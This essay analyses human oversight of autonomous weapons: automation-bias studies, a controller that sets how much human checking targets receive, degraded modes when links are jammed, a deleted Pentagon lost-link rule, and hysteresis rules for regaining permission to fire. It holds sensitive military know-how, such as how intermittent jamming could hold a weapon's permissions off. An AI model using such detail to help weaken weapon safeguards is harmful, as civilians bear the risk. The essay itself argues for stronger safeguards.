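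When an operator runs out of time to respond, an approval requirement is safer than a veto because the weapon does not attack without an answer. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, therefore calls the approval requirement a natural fail-safe. He measures the danger of an autonomous weapon partly by the damage it can do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it. For example, if a faulty weapon attacks every five seconds and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice and stop it, it could make about four wrong attacks, and ten weapons with the same fault could make about 40.

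The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack. A weapon could do this by measuring the delay on its link and, if the delay would leave the operator too little time, holding its attack as if the link were lost.

### Experiments on automation bias

Two recent experiments with military participants found less automation bias than many legal scholars fear. These scholars expect officers to approve whatever an AI recommends, much as the Patriot crew accepted the software's classification of the Tornado.

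*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

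In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates look low because the AI's advice was correct in about half the trials. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

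Both groups apparently rejected correct advice much more often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. But these figures probably overstate their distrust. The calculation uses about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include participants who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues say their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

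The experimenters also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, though these descriptions were unrelated to the advisers' accuracy. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with a "tested" adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of well-judged trust, which is reasonable, since tested systems usually deserve more trust. But relying on such a label protects cadets only to the extent that the label is accurate.

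Staying sceptical was probably also easier in the experiment than it would be in real operations. The advice was wrong half the time, whereas a real system might be right for months before it made a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong "algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to rely on the software, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants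 approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap.

Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. A preference for human advice also doesn't show that participants would catch the machine's mistakes. More detail is useful if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones, but could do harm if it only makes them approve more of both.

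Distrusting a system when it is right can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. Training therefore has to match operators' trust to the system's accuracy in the conditions they face, rather than teach general scepticism.

Even an operator who trusts the software the right amount can assess only the options on the screen. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the software's choice, from cases where AI has narrowed the options before the commander knows there was a choice. In the second case, more time to study the screen would not reveal the missing options.

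### A controller that decides how much people must check

Checking every recommendation equally closely would take more analysts than an army has in a large war. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Army War College researchers Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect such a war to produce thousands of targets a day. They propose a software controller that decides how much human checking each target needs.

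The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories at once. This avoids a sharp cutoff, where a score of 79 would send a target to an analyst and a score of 80 would let it through. It works as follows:

1. The controller receives two numbers from 0 to 100: the AI's confidence in its result and the commander's tolerance for risk. The confidence can change with each target and stage of the process. The commander sets the risk tolerance on a dial and might leave it alone for some time.
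2. It sorts each number into overlapping categories of low, moderate and high. In the researchers' example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high.
3. It applies nine rules, one for each pair of categories. Low confidence with low risk tolerance calls for maximum human involvement, moderate with moderate calls for moderate involvement, and high with high calls for the minimum.
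4. It gives each rule a weight. In the example four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
5. It averages the results, counting minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. An average below 0.25 means minimum oversight, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

In the example, the moderate-moderate rule contributes 0.5. If the other three rules called for minimum, moderate and maximum involvement, the average would be 0.5 and the target would get moderate oversight.

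Under maximum oversight, a person must verify the AI's output at every stage, from detecting the target to choosing a weapon and checking the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Under minimum oversight, the AI completes all those stages by itself. Moderate oversight works the same way, except that a person must step in if the AI's confidence in the target or its assessment of the risk fails a strict threshold. At all three levels, a person must validate the target and authorise the attack.

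A commander might turn the dial down in a city full of civilians, and up in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The design usefully makes the commander state how much risk is acceptable, and the setting could be recorded for investigators.

The paper describes a design and leaves experiments to future work, so it offers no evidence that the controller would save time or prevent mistakes.

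Much would depend on the final human decision. A commander is most likely to accept more risk in a desperate battle, when targets are arriving fastest. The officer who authorises attacks would then have the most cases to decide and the fewest earlier checks to rely on. If five officers shared 300 targets an hour, each target would get one minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had. Lowrance and colleagues suggest spreading the work among officers at several levels of command, which would help only if the other headquarters were less busy.

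### If the AI's confidence is wrong

The controller treats the AI's confidence score as a probability, which works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the AI is right. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that image-recognition software is likely to make mistakes when a scene does not resemble its training data. Their example is a program trained on exposed targets in summer, which analysts then use on partly hidden targets in winter.

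The program's scores may not fall when its accuracy does. Suppose it gives 1,000 winter detections a score of 95, but only 70 percent are correct. The commander would expect about 50 mistakes, but there would be 300. Because the scores were high, the controller would bypass the analysts and send all 1,000 detections to the officer making the final decision, if the commander's risk tolerance was also high. This would reduce human checking where it was most needed. The risk dial wouldn't reveal the problem, because the commander would be choosing a level of risk based on false information.

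Scores that are too low would cause less danger but more delay. The controller would send too many correct detections to analysts, and the queue it was meant to shorten would grow. Targets that the AI misses get no score, so the controller cannot flag them. The researchers want analysts to look for those targets in some of the raw images, without cues from the AI.

Analysts could check calibration in a similar way, by regularly and randomly sampling high-scoring detections from the current battlefield and comparing the scores with the share that were correct. If accuracy fell, the force could require maximum oversight until engineers corrected the scores. The controller's design allows for more inputs, so it could also take a third input measuring how unfamiliar a scene is.

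Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to require from how often people correct its decisions. That would be risky without independent checks. If tired officers approved nearly everything, the software would receive few corrections and could learn to require even less oversight.

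## What the weapon may do when the link is cut

Every safeguard that relies on an operator stops working when the link is cut. The weapon can then act only on instructions people loaded earlier, which define its degraded mode. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most of its future operations. If he is right, weapons may spend much of their time in a degraded mode, and officers should plan that mode as carefully as the rest of the mission.

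### Five degraded modes, from strictest to loosest

This list ranks the modes by how freely the weapon may use force.

1. Abort or return. The weapon breaks off any attack and flies home, or goes somewhere it can safely land or destroy itself. The force gives up the mission. If the weapon is a one-way munition that cannot land, the force loses that too.
2. Wait. The weapon stays in a set area until the link comes back or its time runs out. The force keeps the chance of a later attack, but the weapon uses up fuel or battery and the enemy has longer to shoot it down.
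3. Keep observing. The weapon goes on searching and recording but may not attack. The force gives up the chance to strike immediately, and whatever the weapon finds will be old news by the time anyone hears of it.
4. Finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. The operator gives up the power to call it off.
5. Attack a new target of an approved kind. The commander gives up any human judgment about the particular object that the weapon hits.

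A weapon that may only return, wait or observe cannot attack, so if something goes wrong, the force usually only misses an opportunity. There is still some danger, because a drone flying home carries live explosive, and one that waits until its battery dies will come down somewhere. Planners have to consider the people underneath when they choose the route home and the waiting area.

The risk of letting a drone finish its attack after the link is cut depends on how long it has left to fly. If the drone is two seconds from impact, its operator probably could not have reacted in time even with a link. If it is four minutes away, soldiers near the target may surrender or a bus may stop beside the target, and the drone will still attack. A commander can reduce this risk by letting the weapon finish only when impact is seconds away.

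The weapon also has to track the same object until it strikes. Suppose the chosen truck drives behind a barn and a similar truck comes out the other side. A drone that attacks the second truck has selected a new target without permission. Software that loses track of its target should therefore switch to a stricter mode instead of looking for the closest match.

Some cases are harder to classify, such as Tan's example of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. A drone that attacks one of those tanks could be finishing the chosen attack or starting a new one.

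Enemy jamming prevents the attack if a drone must return or wait when it loses its link, but a drone with permission to choose new targets can go on to attack without supervision. The enemy then in effect decides when supervision ends. Before giving this permission, a commander can test it by assuming that the link will fail a minute after launch. If the launch would then be unacceptable, the weapon should not have the permission.

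One mission can combine several modes. A drone might finish its attack if impact is seconds away. Otherwise, it might keep observing until half its battery is gone, then fly home.

### Corbett's drones that search and report

In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Corbett describes a mission in which drones keep working without a link but do not have to attack. He starts from "commander's intent", the Army's way of guiding subordinates who may lose contact with headquarters. The commander states the operation's intended result and its key tasks, which are the significant activities the force must perform. Corbett thinks the key tasks are the easiest part to turn into instructions for a machine because they are discrete and well defined.

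In his fictional scenario, a ground unit has to find important enemy systems so that artillery or other weapons can destroy them.

1. Before launch, the unit loads the key tasks, a list of the enemy systems in order of importance, and the named areas where it expects to find them. It can also load information such as the location of friendly forces.
2. The unit launches small drones with cameras and potentially lethal payloads. Jamming soon cuts them off, and the operators can no longer steer them or use their cameras or weapons.
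3. The drones revert to the key tasks. They fly to the named areas in order, while recognition software checks the video for anything on the list. If the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too, the drones estimate their position from their own movements and from a map they build of their surroundings.
4. When the software finds a match, the drone estimates the object's grid coordinates.
5. The drone heads back to where it lost the link, then on towards its operator until the link returns. It transmits the target's location, and the operator sends it out again with the same tasks or new ones.

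The drones never need to fire, so under this plan jamming mainly delays the unit's reports. If a drone has to fly six kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour before it can report, its information will be six minutes old. In that time a truck at 50 kilometres an hour could have gone five kilometres. The plan therefore suits targets that stay put for a while, such as a supply depot, better than moving vehicles.

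Corbett acknowledges that the coordinates would probably lead another unit to use lethal force. A person then has a chance to question the choice of target. But in Corbett's account the drone transmits a location, and an artillery officer could learn little from that about whether the software had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher. The officer could check this much better if the drone also sent the image that the software had matched to a target.

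Soldiers can use their commander's intent to invent new tasks when the old ones stop making sense. Corbett's drones can only carry out tasks from a list, so their instructions are closer to a detailed order. If the enemy has left all the named areas, the drones will search them anyway. Corbett thinks specific, closed tasks are a good way to keep people involved in decisions to attack. He is probably right, but the drones lose much of the flexibility that makes intent useful to soldiers.

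Corbett leaves open whether a drone without a link should ever attack. A unit could make destroying the target one of the key tasks, and the drone would have to use its weapon without further approval. He says existing policies would govern this, citing the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and notes that lethal force without explicit human approval remains controversial. He does not say whether an officer should be allowed to load such a task. Doing so would normally subject the drone to the Pentagon's senior review.

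When Corbett wrote the essay, the underlying technology existed, but no single military drone combined all of it. He also found no research that applied navigation without satellites to locating targets. An error in the drone's position carries over into the coordinates it reports, so a unit would need to know how large that error might be before firing at those coordinates.

### Autonomy from launch

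David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, would give disconnected weapons much more freedom. He and Isaac Flanagan set out the idea in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They report that Ukrainian and Russian drones increasingly fall back on onboard programming when jamming cuts their links. They see the next step as "autonomy from launch", in which a weapon works independently from the start of its mission.

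Unlike a cruise missile on a fixed path, such a weapon would adapt to events and coordinate with other machines. While communications lasted, people would monitor it and could redirect it or call it off. If the link were cut, it could continue the mission by choosing among actions the commander had authorised.

Most of the commander's work would happen before launch. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to state which actions the weapon may take, which it may not, and what it should do in conditions nobody anticipated. The instructions would also set boundaries, time limits, permitted targets and criteria for aborting. In their example, a commander authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

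If the link fails, the weapon can still attack in most of the corridor. Near the school, where a person must confirm the target, it should not attack until the link returns. It will hold fire there only if its software treats the lack of an answer as a refusal. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to program fail-safes instead of assuming that they exist, and this rule would be one of the most important.

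Such a ban could close most of a town to disconnected weapons. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres, so one school or clinic per square kilometre could be enough. That is probably sensible, but it means the order would let these weapons act alone mainly in open country. The ban also protects only mapped sites, which may not include a clinic that recently opened in a basement.

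Petraeus and Flanagan argue mainly from speed. They predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose, because formations of autonomous weapons will exploit brief openings before it can respond. These formations could also continue an offensive after jamming has cut links across whole sectors.

There isn't much evidence for this prediction yet. Its proponents acknowledge that autonomy from launch exists only in an early form, with thousands of drones using AI-assisted targeting among millions of remotely controlled ones. In the one uncrewed assault they describe in detail, which Ukrainian forces carried out in December 2024, people controlled the machines throughout and lost none to jamming. The assault shows that careful planning can sometimes keep the links working, though it doesn't refute a forecast about future wars.

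They also warn that if one side's weapons attack at machine speed, the other side's automatic defences may respond in kind, and within minutes both could be in a wider fight that no commander intended. They want people to keep deciding when to escalate and whether a strike serves political aims.

Calling off an attack by a formation of drones will be hard after the link fails. Suppose two governments agree a ceasefire at noon, and a disconnected formation has permission to attack until three o'clock. The formation could go on breaking the ceasefire for three hours, so a large formation needs a short time limit even more than a single drone does.

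The United States has no joint doctrine for autonomous formations, according to Petraeus and Flanagan, and revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, or about 32 times in 15 months. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest letting theatre commanders publish interim guidance for units to test. This approach would suit instructions for degraded modes, because exercises under jamming would quickly show which ones do not work. But senior officials would still need to decide whether a weapon may attack new targets without a link. Otherwise, each theatre could gradually loosen that rule for itself.

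### The case for keeping a tether

Schwencke (2026) takes the opposite side in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*. He argues that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one", so the case for a tether does not rest on ethics alone.

Even a commander who cared only about winning would have good reasons to want a link. Friendly troops may advance into an area that was clear at launch, and without a link nobody can redirect the weapon. New intelligence may show that the target is a decoy. If faulty software causes one weapon to make a mistake, an operator who sees it can stop the others before they repeat it. A link also shows the unit what it has hit, so it doesn't waste a second weapon on the same target.

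The link to the human operator is the easiest part of the system for an enemy to attack. CSIS calls it the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. If policy allowed a weapon to operate only with a working link, an enemy with enough jammers could make the weapon useless. Fibre-optic cables would help in some places but would limit the weapon's range.

Requiring a link for the whole flight is the most demanding policy and the easiest for an enemy to defeat. A less strict policy could let the weapon fly, search and return without a link, but require contact with a person before it attacks a target that nobody has chosen. Corbett's drones would satisfy that policy, since they regain contact before anyone fires. The weapons in Petraeus and Flanagan's corridor would not, because they could find and attack armoured vehicles without contacting anyone.

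How much this limited tether hinders a weapon depends on the target. An armoured column may be gone before a drone can report it, whereas a depot will probably still be there. The tether would do little to hinder missile defence aboard a crewed ship, where the operators are on board with the weapon and do not need a radio link.

A limited tether seems a better starting point than a continuous link or general permission to attack without one. It allows much of the searching that jamming would otherwise prevent, and it keeps a person involved in choosing the target. A force could then make exceptions, in a small area and for a short time, for targets that civilian objects rarely resemble, such as air-defence radars. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that the target would probably be gone before a drone could report it.

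### The sentence that the Pentagon dropped in 2023

American policy used to have an explicit rule on lost links. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applied it to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels. Designers had to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and attack any target or specific target group that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule remained in place after an administrative revision in 2017.

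The rule let a disconnected drone finish an attack on a target its operator had chosen, but not look for a new one. It covered degraded as well as lost communications, so it would also have applied to a drone that still received commands but could no longer send back video.

The rule did not ban all autonomous attacks. A military service could ask senior officials to approve a weapon that did not comply. The rule also did not apply to weapons designed to be autonomous from the start, most of which needed senior approval anyway.

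The 2023 directive has no such sentence, though it tightened some of the related rules.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost link | An uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon must not select and attack new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep within those limits | It must end the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing | It must end the engagement or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
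| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it will |
| Weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | No explicit rule | Senior review, unless an exemption applies |

The two versions lead to much the same result when designers build in a fallback deliberately. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so the U.S. Department of Defense would not give it the exemption from review for semi-autonomous weapons.

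Deleting the 2012 sentence matters more if the weapon chooses a new target by accident, because that sentence required a design that would prevent this. The 2023 exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to work, and a drone that attacks the wrong truck because of a fault was never intended to be autonomous.

Designers still have a general duty to reduce unintended engagements, including those caused by jamming, and a careful engineer would probably derive the old rule from that duty. But having the rule in writing also gave testers an obvious check. They could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything that nobody had selected.

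The requirement to stop or obtain input applies when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits, so losing the link does not by itself trigger it. Scharre reads the new wording as preventing the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons without limits of time and geography. But if a loitering munition with two hours to search a marked area lost its link after ten minutes, it could stay within both limits, and the rule would not make it stop. A commander could probably address this by making a working link one of the mission's "operational constraints", so that the weapon would have to end an engagement when the link failed.

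The Pentagon's general explanation for the update does not account for the deletion. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a department news item, Garamone says the core of the policy remained unchanged and attributes the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. In *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) likewise describes the update as an effort to clarify the policy without changing much of its substance. Neither she nor Scharre, who annotated the changes he considered most significant, mentions the deleted sentence.

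The drafters may have thought the new rule on autonomous modes made it redundant, or they may have wanted to leave more room for drones that have to work under jamming. Both explanations are guesses, but the first fits better with the department's claim that the core had not changed.

Few precedents show how the Pentagon treats lost links in practice. Kahn cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and by March 2023 she had seen no evidence that this had changed.

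The rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026 gave the Pentagon a chance to restore the sentence. The department could go further and require every armed uncrewed weapon to have a documented degraded mode, including weapons exempt from the senior review. Reviewers could then compare the documented mode with what the weapon does when testers cut its link. The requirement would leave open how much freedom a disconnected weapon should have, but somebody would have to decide that openly before units received the weapon.

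## How a weapon loses and regains permission to fire

A degraded mode determines what a weapon may do while its link is down. But a jammed link often comes back for a few seconds and then drops again. If the weapon's software restores permission to attack whenever the signal improves, an enemy who operates the jammer partly controls when the weapon may fire.

Burak Oktenli proposed in an August 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a weapon should lose a permission at once when the evidence supporting it fails, but regain it slowly. Oktenli is an independent researcher with a degree in computer science and engineering, and is completing a master's in applied intelligence at Georgetown University. The essay reports no tests of the idea.

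### Oktenli's four parts

In Oktenli's example, a loitering munition is flying inside an area that a commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, one good reading can restore permission in full. When readings hover around a limit, permission can come and go repeatedly, which he calls "permission flapping".

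He would restore a permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input. Some missions might need a combination of these. His proposal has four parts:

1. Designers specify the evidence that each kind of action needs. Navigating, transmitting, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out would each have a separate list. A list might include healthy sensors, reliable navigation, recent data and the operator's status. Legal and operational reviewers would see these lists before units receive the weapon.
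2. The software follows different rules for losing and regaining permission. Failure of a mandatory condition takes effect immediately. Recovery takes longer, so that one clean video frame cannot cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted data.
3. The software ties a restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the position estimate or the software version then changes, the old permission does not carry over.
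4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They plot the weapon's permissions over time during jamming and spoofing, and check whether permissions shrink when they should, return too early, or switch back and forth under pulsed interference.

Oktenli also says that a permission to fire should not carry over when the sensor frame changes. He presumably means that the software must check that each new frame still shows the same target. A permission that expired with every frame would be useless, since a camera that takes 30 frames a second would end it after 33 milliseconds.

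Independent confirmation is also hard to get from the link and satellite navigation, because one jammer can block both, and the enemy can restore both by turning it off. A camera that compares the ground with a stored map would be a better second source than satellite navigation, because radio jamming does not affect it.

### Why he rejects a universal number

Oktenli does not say how long a weapon should wait, because he thinks it depends on the mission. A short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians. A 20-second wait might be reasonable for a munition that can circle for an hour, but it would be too long for a ship with a missile 15 seconds away. He therefore wants the Pentagon to require a process for setting the rule, rather than require a particular waiting time.

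This leaves open who decides how long a weapon must wait before it regains permission to fire. Oktenli says commanders do not need to manage every sensor threshold, and he wants the recovery rule included in requirements, legal review, test plans and tactics. A commander in a hurry could follow that process and still set the wait close to zero. The officials who approve the weapon could prevent this by setting a minimum wait for each type of mission, which the commander could lengthen but not shorten.

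### Hysteresis and a worked example

The proposal draws on the engineering idea of hysteresis, in which a system's response depends on its history as well as the current reading. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. At 19 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. With a single limit, the boiler could switch on and off constantly as the temperature wavered around it, which engineers call "chattering".

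Suppose a drone may attack only while its link is good enough for an operator to stop it. The drone's software rates the link from 0 to 100 every five seconds. All the numbers here are invented. The table compares three rules:

- **One threshold.** The drone has permission whenever the reading is 60 or more.
- **Two thresholds.** The drone loses permission below 60 and regains it at 75 or more.
- **Two thresholds and a wait.** The drone loses permission below 60 and regains it only after the reading has stayed at 75 or more for 15 seconds.

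| Time (seconds) | Link quality | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 71 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 57 | No | No | No |
| 15 | 63 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | 55 | No | No | No |
| 25 | 66 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | 58 | No | No | No |
| 35 | 78 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40 | 59 | No | No | No |
| 45 | 77 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 | 80 | Yes | Yes | No |
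| 55 | 84 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 | 86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Changes in permission** | | **8** | **4** | **2** |

With one threshold, the drone loses and regains permission four times in a minute. The second threshold halves the number of changes, but the single good reading at 35 seconds still briefly restores permission. With the wait, the drone loses permission once and regains it once.

This stability reduces the time the drone has permission to fire. If each reading holds until the next one, the drone has permission for 40 of the 60 seconds under the first rule, 30 under the second and 10 under the third.

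Under all three rules, the drone loses permission at the same moment. Lowering the threshold for losing permission, say to 45, would also reduce chattering, but this drone would then have kept its permission for the whole minute, even when the link was poor. Oktenli's rule avoids that by delaying only the return of permission.

The control engineering textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that too short a wait between switches can make a system unstable, while too long a wait makes it slow to respond. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a machine that hands control to a cautious program when risk is high and takes it back only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds. The paper proves that adding this wait preserves its mathematical guarantee about the machine's behaviour, though the cautious program is in charge in more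 situations.

A timer is only an indirect way of checking that a system has recovered. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) replaces fixed waits with a check of the machine's state. The main program takes over again once the machine is in a region where its stability is mathematically guaranteed. For a weapon, 15 seconds of good signal shows that the link works, but not that the truck on the screen is still a military truck. A new image examined by an operator would be much better evidence of that.

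### When a safety system should let go

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar choice for software that takes over from a pilot or another program to prevent an accident. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the warning clears. A "latched" system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a certain configuration, or a person assessing the problem and returning control. These conditions closely resemble Oktenli's options.

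Their main example is the system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his jet went into a dive. The software rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software holds the recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that avoids a collision.

Software can calculate fairly reliably whether a jet will clear a hill, but it cannot establish as reliably that a vehicle is a lawful target. It is therefore more important for a weapon's release condition to involve a person.

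The F-16 system also shows the danger of intervening too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false manoeuvre would probably make pilots turn the system off. Similarly, if a weapon abandoned its attack whenever its link dropped briefly, its crew might press for looser limits or look for a way around them. A weapon should lose permission immediately when a mandatory condition fails, but designers have to choose those conditions carefully.

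### Whether jamming would create a safe area

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack can jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is already attacking links, navigation and sensors, and that leaving permissions unchanged does not defeat those attacks but "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

He would have planners decide before the mission what a jammed weapon can still usefully do. It might navigate, observe, track a target, reposition, relay data or return to a set area, much as in the stricter degraded modes. It would lose only the permissions that depended on evidence that had failed. It could still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors gave consistent readings, but others would need outside confirmation.

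Retaining only non-lethal functions works well for a reconnaissance drone but less well for a weapon whose mission is to strike. Suppose a loitering munition with 30 minutes of battery has to destroy a gun that is shelling a town, and may attack only with a working link. The enemy jams the area and cuts the link, so the munition can see the gun but cannot attack it or relay its position. It could fly out of the jamming to report, but the gun might move in the meantime. If it stays, its battery runs out while the gun keeps firing. The munition can perform every function on Oktenli's list that is still available to it without making the town any safer.

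A waiting period can also let an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming. With the 15-second wait in the worked example, an enemy could keep the weapon from regaining permission to fire by breaking the link for one second in every 15, as long as the weapon detected each break. The jammer would transmit only about 7 percent of the time, and under the single threshold the weapon would have had permission for the other 93 percent.

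Oktenli argues against restoring permission quickly because intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming. But such interference is also a problem for slow recovery. His rule makes it harder for the enemy to trick a weapon into regaining permission, but easier to stop the weapon from regaining it at all.

A looser timer would not fully solve this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an "average" waiting rule, which allows some quick switches if the average interval between switches is long enough. A weapon might similarly regain permission if its link had been good for 50 of the last 60 seconds. Brief pulses every 15 seconds would leave about 56 good seconds, so the weapon would regain permission soon after each pulse. But it would also lose permission at each pulse, so the flapping would return.

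The first part of Oktenli's proposal answers the objection better. Jamming the link protects a target only if permission to attack depends on the link. For an air-defence radar, a commander might require the munition's radar receiver and camera to agree, and jamming the link would affect neither. Officials would still have to approve an autonomous weapon for this use. For trucks near a village, the commander might insist that a person confirm the target. Jamming would then protect the trucks, and the commander would have to accept that or use another weapon.

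Requiring human confirmation therefore leaves some targets safe from attack. Planners should weigh this drawback for each type of target before launch, including any harm to civilians if the weapon doesn't fire.

### What American tests already cover

Oktenli thinks the Pentagon already requires most of what his proposal needs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It gives cognitive electronic attack, which broadly means jamming that uses AI to adapt to its target, as an example of what such testing covers. Its requirements include:

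- **Attacks on the AI.** Live-fire testing must cover attempts to corrupt the AI's data or deceive the system, and must consider the openings that its data, model and sensors give an enemy.
- **Degraded states.** Testers must combine real equipment with simulation to explore failures and learn how well the system works when it is degraded.
- **Operators.** Testers must assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected range of performance, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.
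- **Safer modes.** Test organisations must support monitoring of systems in service, such as the ability to return to a safer mode when something goes wrong.

The Department of Defense manual provides for a system to enter a safer mode but sets no conditions for leaving it. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, because test procedures for them are not yet mature.

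The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons comes closer to the issue with its "state transition matrix", which describes the weapon's ability to move from one operating state to another. A simple matrix for a drone might look like this:

| From | To observing | To tracking | To attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Already there | Yes | No |
| Tracking | Yes | Already there | Yes, with a good link |
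| Attacking | Yes | Yes | Already there |

This matrix shows that the drone can go from tracking to attacking, but not how long the link must stay good first or how often the drone might switch in a minute. A drone with one threshold and a drone with a 15-second wait could have identical matrices, even though they behave very differently under jamming.

If engineers cut the wait from 15 seconds to one, they might therefore see no change in the matrix that would require retesting the whole weapon. The directive also has a general requirement to check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. That check could still catch the problem, but only if somebody had listed the wait as one of those features.

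Oktenli says there is no explicit requirement to measure "the permission state over time", which is a fair criticism of the manual and the directive. A weapon could regain permission too early several times during a jamming trial and still hit the right target at the end. A tester would see those errors in a chart of the weapon's permissions during the trial, but not in the final result alone.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which Oktenli does not discuss, describes ways to make such a chart. It recommends deliberately causing network failures to check how a system falls back and recovers, recording the system's internal decisions, and searching for conditions in which small changes make it behave differently. Flapping is most likely under those conditions.

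The guidebook also recommends that testers check the points where people step in. Its example is a driverless vehicle that stops at roadworks, signals for a remote operator to steer it through, and then returns to autonomous driving. But the guidebook is not binding, and its discussion of recovery is mostly about whether a system works again after a fault, while a weapon that works may still lack good enough evidence to fire.

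### Who takes over when the link returns

When the link returns, the operator may have seen nothing from the weapon for 20 minutes. Oktenli would accept new operator input as a reason to restore permission to fire, but he does not always require it, so some weapons could regain permission before anyone had sent them new input.

Civil aviation has a stricter rule for returning to normal flight. *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft from the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, directly adopts standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. When a remotely piloted aircraft's link is interrupted, the draft allows a set "decision time" for the link to recover. If it recovers within that time, the aircraft returns to its normal state. Otherwise, the link counts as lost, and a remote pilot must take some action before the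 aircraft can return to normal.

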